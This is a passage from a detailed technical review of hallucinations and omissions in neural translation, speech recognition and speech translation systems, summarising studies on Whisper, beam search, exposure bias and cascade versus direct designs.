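| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |

The phrase-based system trained on medical text wrote "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless. The neural outputs in the table are good English sentences like those in each system's training data. Koehn and Knowles worried most about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign document, because they can't tell from such a sentence that the translation is wrong.

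The same thing happened with single unknown words. The German for "the police closed in on him" uses the rare verb *einkesselte*. The phrase-based system left the verb in German, and the neural system wrote "police stabbed him".

Two years later, Müller and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer network design, the Transformer, and measured how often hallucinations occurred. They trained a neural and a phrase-based system on medical text, then judged 100 translations of each kind of text without knowing which system produced each one. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the source's content.

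| | Medical text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2% | 2% |
| Phrase-based | 1% | 4% |
| Neural | 2% | 35% |

On unfamiliar text, the two systems failed in different ways but had almost identical scores on BLEU, a standard measure from 0 to 100 that counts the short word sequences an output shares with a human translation. The phrase-based system scored 11.8 and the neural one 11.7, both bad results. The phrase-based system failed mostly by producing broken English, while the neural one failed mostly by producing fluent English that was unrelated to the source text.

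The 35% figure comes from a deliberately harsh test, since few people would translate film dialogue with a system trained only on medical leaflets. When Müller and colleagues trained the neural system on all five kinds of text, its average score on the four non-medical kinds rose from 11.7 to 35.4. The architecture made hallucination possible, but how often users would see it depended largely on the range of the training data.

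The amount of training data also mattered. With about 380,000 words of English–Spanish text, Koehn and Knowles's neural system scored 1.6 on BLEU, while the phrase-based system scored 16.4. The neural system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish meaning "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". With 24 million words it overtook the phrase-based system, and with 386 million it scored 31.1 to the phrase-based system's 28.4.

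### Small changes, memorised sentences and mismatched data

Neural systems could also hallucinate on familiar text. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material" and described a way to provoke them. They made a small change to a source sentence, such as adding one common word at the beginning, and checked whether the new translation still resembled the old one. A person would translate both versions almost identically, but a neural system sometimes produced two translations with practically nothing in common.

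Memorisation was part of the explanation. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained ten German-to-English models on different random subsets of the same 160,000 sentence pairs. If the models trained on a sentence translated it much better than the others did, those models had memorised it instead of learning something general that covered it. The most memorised sentences were odd, such as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

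They then added each of 30 common words in turn to the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 others chosen at random. At least one of the additions caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and only 1 of the random ones. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when they used the crudest measure of memorisation, which counted only exact matches with the human translation.

Mismatched training data caused other hallucinations. Developers collect much of their translated text automatically from the web, and some sentences are paired with the wrong translation. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 deliberately mismatched pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total, and varied how the mismatches repeated.

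In one version, each of 21 German sentences appeared a thousand times, every time with a different unrelated English sentence. When the model translated those German sentences, 76% of the outputs got stuck repeating phrases. One sentence about the US ended "in the past two decades, but the world has been in the past". In another version, each of 21 English sentences appeared a thousand times with different unrelated German ones. The model then tended to insert those English sentences where they did not belong. It translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation, which it had never trained on, as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

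These faults barely affected the overall results. On an ordinary test set, the model trained on clean data scored 33.7 BLEU and the four trained on corrupted data scored between 33.3 and 34.0, so a developer who checked only the score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Hallucinations could also pass from one model to the next, because developers often train one translation model on another's output. By a rough automatic count, the original training text contained 41 hallucination-like pairs, a clean model's translations of it contained 120, and translations by the model that inserted stock sentences contained 688.

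Raunak and colleagues argue that the findings should hold for larger systems, since rare sentences and mismatched pairs occur in any large dataset. That is plausible, but they ran most of their experiments on models with 42 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

### Why a bad start was hard to correct

The token-by-token formula gives another reason for hallucination. In training, the decoder predicts each word of a human translation from the correct words before it. In use, the earlier words are its own and may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias: the model has never practised continuing from a mistake. (A driving model that learns by copying people has a similar problem, because its own steering determines what it sees next.)

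Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that such models rely too much on the words they have already written. They took a model trained on medical text and gave it source sentences from other fields. For each sentence, they computed the probability the model assigned to every word in the correct translation and to every word in a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation's words were clearly more probable only at the start, and after the first few words the probabilities were about the same for both sentences.

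As an invented example, suppose the right first word has a probability of 0.4, the first word of an unrelated sentence has 0.04, and every later word has 0.3 in both. The right translation is ten times more probable after the first word and still only ten times more probable after twenty. If the source had kept its influence, so that each later word of the unrelated sentence had a probability of 0.1, the gap would triple with every word. Without that influence, once the model gets the first word wrong, there is almost no further penalty for finishing the wrong sentence. On medical text, the right first words had a much larger lead, so the model rarely began an unrelated sentence.

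Wang and Sennrich tested whether exposure bias was to blame by training their models further on the models' own translations, mistakes included. The model wrote several complete translations of a sentence, and the training software made the ones closest to the human version more probable. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 33% to 26% in one pair of models and from 35% to 29% in another. Exposure bias was therefore a cause, but about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a simpler remedy, which is to replace some of the earlier words with random ones during training so that the model gets used to imperfect beginnings.

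### When the most probable translation is empty

A decoder can't compare every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible outputs of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Most systems use beam search, which repeatedly extends a small number of partial translations by one token and keeps only the most probable results.

A more thorough search can make translations worse. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search method that was far too slow for practical use but certain to find the output with the highest probability. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with a model that translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was empty, with only an end-of-sentence marker. The BLEU score fell from 30.3 with ordinary beam search to 2.1 with the exact search.

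The formula explains this result, because each additional token multiplies the translation's probability by a number below 1. If each of 20 tokens in a good translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty output has only one factor, the probability of stopping immediately, so it scores higher than the good translation if that probability is above about 1 in 1,250. The problem is worst for long sentences, and the empty output scored highest for nearly all those above 40 tokens.

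Beam search avoided the problem by accident, because it usually discarded the empty output before the longer ones had accumulated their penalties. It missed the most probable output for 58% of sentences, which is partly why its translations were usable. A larger beam missed it less often and tended to produce translations that were too short. Wang and Sennrich found that larger beams also produced more hallucinations. On unfamiliar text, their standard model hallucinated in 27% of sentences when it kept one candidate at a time and in 39% when it kept fifty.

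Developers often correct for length by dividing a translation's log probability by its number of tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne found that this restored normal lengths, but that exact search still did slightly worse than plain beam search. A larger and more refined model ranked the empty output first for 26% of sentences, so better training reduced the fault but did not remove it. They concluded that the models' scores did not properly reflect whether a translation conveyed the source. Users never saw most of these empty outputs, but the same tendency towards short translations may have contributed to the omissions they did see.

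### Translators built on language models

All these measurements are of systems built only to translate, mostly between 2015 and 2021. Many people now translate with general-purpose language models, which also write one token at a time but learn from far more varied text. That should help with unfamiliar material, and early results suggest it does. *Salute the Classic* (2024) trained a language model further on one kind of German–English text and tested it on others. The model did better than the older type of neural translator, but its translations were still noticeably worse on unfamiliar text, where it got specialist terms wrong, used the wrong style and sometimes hallucinated.

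The kinds of hallucination changed too. Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination*, a trade-press summary of research, reports that older systems often got stuck repeating phrases when researchers altered the source slightly, but ChatGPT never did. ChatGPT's failures included answering in the wrong language, adding text that was not in the source, and failing to translate at all. A reader could easily miss an added sentence, though they would notice the wrong language immediately.

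*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on a formal translation task in which paired grammar rules define matching sentences in two languages. Most errors by OpenAI's GPT-5 were wrong words from the right language (comparable to translating "cat" as the French for "dog"), source words left untranslated, and missing words. An untranslated word is as easy to spot as it was in phrase-based output, but a sentence with "dog" in place of "cat" still reads well, so the error is harder to notice.

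The test isolates the ability to follow explicit translation rules, so it indicates which kinds of error persist, but not how often they occur in an ordinary letter or news article. The older percentages can't supply those rates, because the models and their training data have changed too much.

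## Speech recognition: from misheard words to missing and invented passages

End-to-end speech recognisers can drop or invent text, much as neural translators do. How easily this happens depends on whether the design ties each word to a moment in the recording.

### A pipeline that erred like a person

By 2016 an engineered pipeline could transcribe telephone conversations about as accurately as professionals. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system in which several neural acoustic models scored the sound, a 30,000-word vocabulary limited what the system could write, and separately trained language models re-ranked the 500 best candidate transcripts. On calls between strangers, the system got 5.8% of words wrong and the professionals 5.9%. On calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.0%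 and 11.3%. To get a realistic human score, the researchers added the test calls to a transcription company's weekly batch without comment.

The system and the professionals also made similar errors. Both mostly confused, dropped or added short words such as "a", "and", "is" and "it", though neither added many words. The professionals' most common single error was leaving out "I". They dropped more words than the system, perhaps because they skipped words they were unsure of.

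The one large difference between the system and the professionals involved "uh" and "uh-huh". A speaker who says "uh" usually wants to keep talking, while "uh-huh" tells the other person to go on. The system mistook words like "uh" for words like "uh-huh" 74 times, compared with 9 times for the professionals. The confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Xiong and colleagues suspected that inconsistent transcripts in the training data caused it. Their analysis counted the most frequent errors, so it could have missed a rare invented sentence, but the small number of extra words makes one unlikely.

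### How three designs tie words to sound

An end-to-end recogniser has to match a long series of sound slices to a much shorter series of tokens. The three main designs differ in how strictly the output must follow the recording's timeline.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the strictest. The network divides the recording into short steps, for instance of 80 milliseconds, and gives each step one label, which is either a token or a blank meaning "nothing new here". Software then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. If someone says "call me tomorrow" and pauses, the labels might be

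call call – me me – tomorrow tomorrow – – –

which reduce to "call me tomorrow". Many label sequences reduce to the same transcript, so the model adds up their probabilities. Write x for the recording, y for the transcript and a_t for the label at step t. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_a ∏_t P(a_t | x),

where the sum covers every label sequence a that reduces to y.

A CTC transcript can't have more tokens than the recording has steps, and it ends when the recording does. CTC also predicts each token without using the ones already written, so a wrong word does not directly make the next one more likely to be wrong. Typical CTC errors are therefore local: a misheard word, or a missing one where the blank was more probable than the right token.

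A transducer adds a small network that takes the tokens written so far as its input. At each moment in the recording, the model either writes a token and stays where it is or outputs a blank and moves one step forward, and it stops at the end of the recording. Because each token now depends on the earlier ones, the model can write a familiar phrase instead of what the speaker said. It can also write several tokens at one moment, although developers usually cap the number, so short invented phrases are possible but a long loop is unlikely.

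The attention-based encoder-decoder, which works like the neural translators described above, ties its output least closely to the recording's timeline. Before writing each token, the model computes attention weights, which determine how much each part of the recording contributes. These weights don't have to move forward through the recording or cover all of it. If they jump ahead, a passage goes missing. If they keep returning to the same place, the decoder can keep repeating a phrase. If they settle on a pause, the decoder's next words depend largely on those it has already written. The transcript ends only when the decoder outputs an end marker or reaches a length limit. OpenAI's Whisper, the most studied recogniser in research on hallucination, has this design.

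A strict timeline limits when a model can output words, but it does not guarantee that the words match the audio. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed parts of the encoders in one CTC model and one transducer. Bypassing a middle block had little effect, but bypassing the final one changed the transcript of nearly every recording. They describe the resulting loss of guidance from the audio as a precondition for hallucination, but do not claim that it explains hallucinations in ordinary use.

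### Fewer wrong words, more missing ones

Children's speech is a hard test for recognisers because it varies more than adults' speech in pitch, pace and pronunciation. Shivakumar and Narayanan (2021), in *End-to-End Neural Systems for Automatic Children Speech Recognition*, gave it to a pipeline and to several end-to-end models, all trained on adults reading audiobooks. These are the errors on recordings of American pupils in grades 3 to 5 talking to a virtual science tutor, as a share of the words spoken:

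| | Wrong words | Missing words | Extra words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 32.7% | 3.7% | 11.6% | 47.9% |
| CTC | 14.4% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 25.5% |
| Attention-based | 14.8% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 29.0% |

The end-to-end models made far fewer errors in total than the pipeline but left out about twice as many words. Architecture may not be the reason, because the end-to-end models had learned from more than 50,000 hours of speech and the pipeline from only 960. The way the models searched for a transcript also mattered. Adding a separate language model to the CTC system raised missing words from 7.1% to 11.1% and reduced wrong words.

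Shivakumar and Narayanan then trained all the systems further on about 200 hours of children's speech. After this training, the pipeline left out 5.9% of words, CTC 5.0% and the attention-based model 7.0%. Only the attention-based models still left out more words than the pipeline, so end-to-end learning did not always lead to more missing words.

The attention-based models did much worse on a second collection, in which children from kindergarten to grade 10 answered an interviewer's questions. These recordings averaged about 100 seconds, compared with about 10 for the science tutor. Before the extra training, one attention-based model left out 57% of the words, while a CTC model left out 14.5% and the pipeline 7%. The attention-based model still left out at least 45% after the extra training.

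Differences in training data can't explain this collapse. Attention-based models trained on the same 960 hours as the pipeline had word error rates of 85% to 94% on the long recordings, compared with 54% for the pipeline. Yet when tested on adults reading audiobooks, one of them had the lowest error rate of any model trained on those 960 hours (2.4%, compared with 5.9% for the pipeline), so a developer who tested only on audiobooks would have chosen that model.

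Shivakumar and Narayanan blame how loosely attention-based models tie words to points in the recording. These models have to learn for themselves which sounds go with which words, and the varied pace of children's speech makes this harder. On the science-tutor recordings, the attention-based models trained only on adult speech also got sharply worse when a child said more than about 60 words. The CTC models held up until about 100 words, and the pipeline kept improving as recordings got longer.

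### Invented sentences in Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, and it was more accurate than its competitors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large outside test of how often Whisper invented text. The test used nearly 40 hours of interviews, cut into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. The interviewees were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. They talked about their lives, described pictures and retold stories such as Cinderella.

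They ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, while correctly transcribed speech stayed much the same. They therefore used software to flag segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got this roughly right both times, but in April it added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" and in May it added an instruction to dip some sticks in egg wash.

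Koenecke and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because their method missed invented text that was identical in both runs, and they did not count text in the wrong language.

Those segments produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations, and 38% of these transcripts contained at least one kind of harmful content. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and invented names, relationships or health conditions in 13%. What the researchers call false authority, such as thanks to viewers or a link to a website, appeared in 8%. When one speaker mentioned a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that somebody "killed a number of people".

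The 38% figure covers content that could do harm, whether or not it did. "Thank you for watching!" at the end of a retold Cinderella is classed as false authority, although it would probably mislead nobody. Prisons use speech recognition to monitor phone calls, and an invented killing in the transcript of a prisoner's call could be very serious.

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers matched the two groups on age, education and other traits. They suspected that pauses contributed to the gap, since 41% of the average recording from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Across all segments, hallucinations were more likely when a larger share of the recording was silent and when the speaker said more words.

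Pauses seem to be only a small part of the explanation. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with hallucinations were 42.4% silent and segments without them were 40.6% silent. In the control group, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%. According to the study's statistical model, the extra silence in the aphasia group would raise the odds of a hallucination by roughly 28%. But those speakers also said fewer words per segment (12 on average, compared with 16), which would lower the odds by about 20%. The two effects nearly cancel, so most of the gap between the groups probably comes from something else about the speech.

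In December 2023 the researchers reran the 187 segments, and Whisper hallucinated on 12 of them. The drop is too large to be chance, because 125 of the segments had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to an update OpenAI made in late November. They also reran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new hallucination, in which Whisper invented a woman called Dorothy Maxwell.

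### Five providers with none

The researchers also gave the 187 segments to speech recognition services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable hallucinations. They note that most advanced recognisers were end-to-end by then, but they did not establish how each of these services worked. If even one was end-to-end, then end-to-end training alone is not enough to make a recogniser hallucinate as often as Whisper did. OpenAI also reduced Whisper's hallucinations without going back to a pipeline, which supports the same conclusion.

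Whisper's invented passages probably come from its decoder and its training data. The attention-based decoder can keep producing text when nobody is speaking, and phrases like "Thank you for watching!" suggest that the training data included subtitles from online videos.

The comparison is seriously limited because the researchers chose these segments because Whisper had hallucinated on them. If another service also hallucinated on 1.4% of segments, but independently of Whisper, it would fail on two or three of the 187 on average and have about a 7% chance of failing on none. It is unlikely that all five services avoided failure by chance, so as a group they probably hallucinated less than Whisper on this kind of speech. But a service that hallucinated on one segment in a thousand would have an 83% chance of failing on none, so the results can't show that the other services never hallucinate.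 Koenecke and colleagues concluded that hallucination was "currently" specific to OpenAI, and later studies found it in other companies' models.

### Similar error rates, different failures

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested whether models prone to hallucination have a noticeably higher word error rate by creating such models on purpose. They repeated with speech what Raunak and colleagues had done with translation, training five copies of one attention-based model on 360 hours of audiobooks. Four of the copies also learned from recordings paired with the wrong transcripts, which made up roughly 8% of their data.

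| Mismatched training pairs | Error rate, clean speech | Error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 15.7% |
| All different | 8.5% | 19.8% |
| Repeated recordings, different transcripts | 7.0% | 17.6% |
| A few pairs, repeated | 10.7% | 21.3% |
| Different recordings, repeated transcripts | 16.8% | 38.7% |

Frieske and Shi then added a short burst of noise to the start of each test recording. The noise made the model trained on all-different mismatches hallucinate more often, while the mix of errors from the model trained on correct data stayed roughly the same. In one hallucination, the speaker said "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now", but the transcript began "will you let annabel ask her if she sees what it is" and continued with several lines of dialogue that nobody had spoken.

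The paper concludes that word error rate can't be used to distinguish hallucinating models from others. That is slightly too strong, because the model trained on mismatches that were all different scored a little worse, and the one trained on repeated transcripts, which often copied them into its output, scored much worse. But most developers would take a model with an 8.5% error rate for an ordinary recogniser, slightly less accurate than one at 7.3%.

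In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models that nobody had sabotaged. They ran 20 recognisers on court hearings, medical consultations, air traffic control and other speech, and had a language model classify the errors. Some models with low word error rates still hallucinated, and some with high rates rarely did. Hallucinations became more frequent as the speech became less like audiobooks (correlation 0.91). In one legal recording the speaker said "patel para thirty eight page three hundred and fifty five", and a version of Whisper wrote "How much is the tail?" Fourteen of the 20 models were versions of Whisper or smaller models derived from it, so the results are weaker evidence about other designs.

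### Hallucinations beyond Whisper

Human listeners confirmed in 2026 that other companies' recognisers hallucinate on real speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, ran seven models on recordings of companies' earnings calls and selected 3,611 short clips, mostly ones on which the models disagreed strongly. Paid annotators marked every word or phrase that had no basis in the sound. The table gives the share of clips with hallucinations, and the share with loops, for five of the models:

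| Model | Design | Hallucinations | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Whisper large v2 | Attention-based | 43.8% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI Whisper large v3 | Attention-based | 23.8% | 0.5% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B | Attention-based | 33.6% | 0.9% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B-Flash | Attention-based | 30.4% | 3.1% |
| Nvidia Parakeet-TDT | Transducer | 33.7% | 0.2% |

These rates are far higher than users would see, because Barański and colleagues chose difficult clips. The comparison between models is more informative. The transducer looped least, as its forward-only timeline would suggest, but it hallucinated about as often as the two Canary models. Most of its inventions were short stock phrases, and the ten most common made up 83% of its total. Across all the models, the usual inventions were "you", "thank you" and "okay".

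One transducer is too few to show what the design contributes, especially since the models were also trained on different data. The two versions of Whisper have almost the same architecture, yet one hallucinated nearly twice as often, so training matters a great deal.

Even short hallucinations can be harmful. An "okay" or a "yes" that nobody said can make a silent person appear to agree. A language model classified more than a quarter of the hallucinations as seriously distorting the meaning, even for the speech recognizers that mostly invented filler. Hallucinations also occurred in transcripts with only about 6% of words wrong.

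### Whispered speech, second languages and silence

Deletions are still a problem in the newest commercial services. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, November 2026) classifies the dictation errors of eleven systems. On messages read aloud in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe had a word error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had 7.3%. When the same person whispered, the rates rose to 34.7% and 8.8%. Zoom's system left out 28% of the whispered words, and OpenAI's left out 1%.

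That test had only 16 whispered messages from one speaker, but a larger test of 107 speakers gave a similar result, with error rates of 25.0% for Zoom and 2.1% for OpenAI. Two AssemblyAI models cut the last three or more words from 4 of the 16 whispered messages. A message that stops early can look finished, so its sender may not notice the missing words.

It is hard to tell how much the recognition models themselves contributed to these losses. Another system, Qwen3-ASR, left out 32% of the whispered words, but 6% after Mansoor and colleagues relaxed a separate speech detector they had placed in front of it. They could not inspect the commercial services, which may contain similar detectors. A product with an end-to-end recogniser can therefore still lose a sentence because of an engineered module.

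The systems could also drop a whole language from a transcript. The researchers joined English clips to clips in other languages and set each system to expect only English. Google's Gemini, Deepgram and a copy of Whisper that the researchers ran lost the other language in 86% to 99% of these recordings. In 18% of the recordings, Whisper replaced it with an English translation, so the reader would have no sign that the speaker had changed language. OpenAI's newer services lost the other language in far fewer recordings under the same setting, although some people who select English may want other languages left out.

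Some products still invented text when there was no speech. Whisper-1, OpenAI's older hosted service, produced text for all ten clips without speech, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." OpenAI's newer streaming version of Whisper produced none for any of them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a larger test in which Whisper large v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, but they have released their code, English recordings and transcripts so that others can check their results.

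### Loops in long recordings

Recognisers that generate text with a large language model can loop too, and a single loop can dominate test results. In *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following*, Xie, Gaido and colleagues (2026) attached a speech encoder to a language model with 4 billion parameters and gave it 21 long recordings of scientific talks. They tried several ways of splitting the talks. When they split them at detected pauses, the model got stuck repeating itself in 2 of the 21 talks. The word error rate was 16% without the hallucinated output and 102% with it, because the number of inserted words rose from 271 to 13,969.

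When Xie and colleagues cut the talks into fixed 30-second pieces, the same model produced no hallucinated transcripts and had an error rate of 14%. The attention-based decoder made loops possible, but audio preparation determined whether any occurred. The average error rate of 102% describes none of the talks well, since 19 of the 21 had no loop. The researchers used simple pattern matching to remove repeated text, but they note that this misses subtler hallucinations, which don't repeat.

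## Speech translation: both designs compared on the same task

Developers still build speech translators in two ways. A cascade is a pipeline in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text translator translates it. A direct model turns the sound into foreign text without needing a transcript. Researchers can run both on the same recordings and have the same people judge the results. They can't compare an old test car with a new robotaxi under such matched conditions.

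In the recent cascades, the recogniser and the translator are themselves neural networks, each trained end to end on its own task. Comparing these cascades with direct models therefore isolates the effect of removing one interface, the transcript, but it doesn't show what happened when developers gave up pronunciation lexicons and phrase tables.

### How the direct models caught up

IWSLT, a yearly conference on spoken language translation, runs a competition in which teams translate the same recordings. Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) trace the English-to-German results in *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*. The best cascade led the best direct model by 7.4 BLEU points in 2018 and by 1.6 in 2019. In 2020, the best cascade led by 1.0 when the organisers cut the recordings into segments, but trailed by 0.24 when teams cut the recordings themselves.

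Training data accounts for part of the early gap. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared a direct model with a cascade whose parts had the same design. The direct model performed better than the cascade when both had all the training data, but worse when both had only some of it.

Cascades could also use techniques from joint training. In *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation*, Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2020) used the quality of the final translation to improve the recogniser, and trained the translator on several alternative transcripts of each recording. Their cascade, which still produced a transcript, beat a direct model built from the same components and data by up to 5.1 BLEU points.

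### The same talks, corrected by professionals

Bentivogli and colleagues built a cascade and a direct model for translating English into each of German, Spanish and Italian. They tested both systems on 550 segments of TED talks, about 10,000 English words. Two professional translators per language listened to the audio and corrected the output with as few edits as possible. Each translator worked on all 550 segments and saw an equal number of translations from each system, so a translator who tended to make more edits would not favour either system.

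In the table, the cascade's figure comes first and the direct model's second.

| | German | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits per 100 words | 28.7 / 30.2 | 30.0 / 28.2 | 25.7 / 26.1 |
| Mishearings | 147 / 103 | 190 / 148 | 169 / 156 |
| Wrong word forms | 468 / 536 | 535 / 494 | 433 / 470 |
| Word-order errors | 398 / 476 | 308 / 290 | 230 / 226 |
| Missing words | 42 / 58 | 59 / 68 | 96 / 128 |

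Overall, the two designs performed about equally. Only the Spanish difference in edits was larger than chance would explain, and there the system that did worse on edits had the higher automatic BLEU score.

The two systems had similar averages but made their mistakes in different places. In about four segments out of five, one system needed noticeably more correction than the other. The cascade did better on 240 German segments, where it needed 16 edits per 100 words and the direct model needed 41. The direct model did better on 191, where it needed 18 and the cascade needed 45. Neither segment length nor speaking speed predicted which system would do better. Two cascades trained separately might also disagree this often, but nobody checked.

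### A stumble and a pause

The direct models made fewer errors from misheard speech, with 407 across the three languages against 506 for the cascades. One speaker stumbled over the words "to the er- euh Egyptian government". The cascade's German output was *der eruptiven Regierung*, "to the eruptive government". The recogniser had evidently merged the stumble with the start of "Egyptian" to produce a similar-sounding English word, which the translator, working only from the transcript, then translated correctly. The direct model produced *an die Regierung Ägyptens*, "to the government of Egypt".

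Direct models also misrecognize words, and these errors are sometimes harder to notice. When a speaker said "dominated by big, scary guys", the cascade translated the phrase correctly into Spanish, but the direct model's translation described guys belonging to somebody called "Big Kerry", a name that a Spanish reader has little reason to doubt. Bentivogli and colleagues could confirm the cascade's recognition errors by reading its transcripts, but they had to guess at the direct model's from words that sounded like something in the recording. They acknowledge that they may have missed some of the direct model's errors, so its real advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests.

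The talks also contained real cases like Sperber and Paulik's sentence about the niece called Lucy, where even a word-perfect transcript leaves the meaning unclear. One speaker said "Photos like this: construction going on", with a pause after "this". The cascade's translator received the words without punctuation, so "photos like this construction" looked like a single phrase. A translator into Italian has to choose between the readings, because the word for "this" must agree with what it refers to. The cascade wrote *Foto come questa costruzione*, "photos like this construction". The direct model, which had the pause in its input, wrote *Foto come queste: costruzione*, "photos like these: construction".

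Bentivogli and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, and the two designs did about equally well on questions, getting 24 and 25 right out of 31. The fault also lay in the format of this particular interface, since a recogniser that wrote the colon would have passed the pause on.

### Missing words

The direct model left out more words than the pipeline in all three languages, 254 in total against 197, even though it was otherwise the better system in Spanish. When one speaker said "My wife and kids and I, moved to", the direct model's Italian translation left out the kids. The Italian sentence is grammatical and makes sense, so a reader would not suspect that anything was missing. Text translators showed the same weakness when neural networks replaced phrase tables.

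Two details weaken the result. Between 10% and 20% of the missing words were fillers such as "well" and "you know", which a subtitler might cut on purpose. The count also excluded translations that needed more than 40 edits per 100 words, so it can't show which design lost whole passages more often.

People found it hard to tell the systems apart. The researchers gave an expert in each language ten blocks of ten sentences, each translated by both systems, and asked which was which. The German expert got seven blocks right, helped by the direct model's tendency to follow English word order, and the Spanish and Italian experts got four each. A simple program that compared word sequences was right about 80% of the time with blocks of 20 sentences. The designs therefore produced consistent differences in the text, but these were mostly too subtle for a reader to use.

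### Cascades return with language models

The two designs were at parity in 2021, but large language models soon improved both and reopened the comparison. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 systems on 16 collections of recordings. Twelve were cascades of a recogniser and a language model, six were language models that take speech as input, and four were speech models that translate without a large language model. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the best speech language models matched or beat them in several conditions. The four systems without a large language model generally did worse than the others.

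The type of recording changed the ranking. With background noise, all but one of the speech language models held up at least as well as the cascades. Papi and colleagues read the cascades' output and found that the recognisers often hallucinated in noise, and that the language models passed on the invented text or elaborated it. This is the same problem as in the "eruptive government" example, but a more fluent translator can turn the bad transcript into a convincing sentence. On emotional speech, however, the cascades were steadier than all but one of the speech language models. The cascades' translators never received the tone of voice, so models with access to intonation evidently do not always use it.

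People also marked errors in 480 translations by one system of each type. They found 6 omissions by the cascade, 10 by the speech language model and 5 by the direct model without a language model. The direct model's count does not fit the earlier finding about missing words, but these counts are too small to confirm or refute it.

Cascades also beat direct systems in the IWSLT competition in both 2024 and 2025, Papi and colleagues report. The 2025 round drew 32 teams, according to Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*. A cascade can now be more complex than a simple chain. For their entry, Koneru, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *KIT’s Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*, ran several recognisers on the same speech and had a language model merge the transcripts, so an error by one recogniser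 did not necessarily reach the translator.

Those results influenced the 2026 entries. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a system built as a cascade partly because cascades had succeeded the year before and partly because each component could be chosen separately. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes another cascade for the same task, in which systems translate while the speaker is still talking. These teams' choices don't show that cascades are better for every language. In *Ti-Audio* (2026), a direct model for Tibetan, which has little training data, translated speech better than the cascades its developers compared it with.

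### A transcript inside the model

If a direct model forms something like a transcript internally, removing the interface has changed what people can inspect more than how the system works. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested this idea on speech language models, using classification and question answering instead of translation. For three of the models, he built a cascade from the Whisper recogniser and the speech model's own language model. He then checked whether the cascade and the speech model gave the same answer to each question, including the same wrong answers.

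One direct model, Ultravox, was nearly indistinguishable from its cascade on some tasks. When both got the topic of a news item wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model rather than from speech recognition. Other errors began with misrecognised speech. In a question about a "mountie", a Canadian police officer, both systems mistook the word for "Amante", lost the clue to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. A direct model can evidently make this classic pipeline error too. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed with its cascade much less, so the resemblance depends on how developers connect the speech to the language model.

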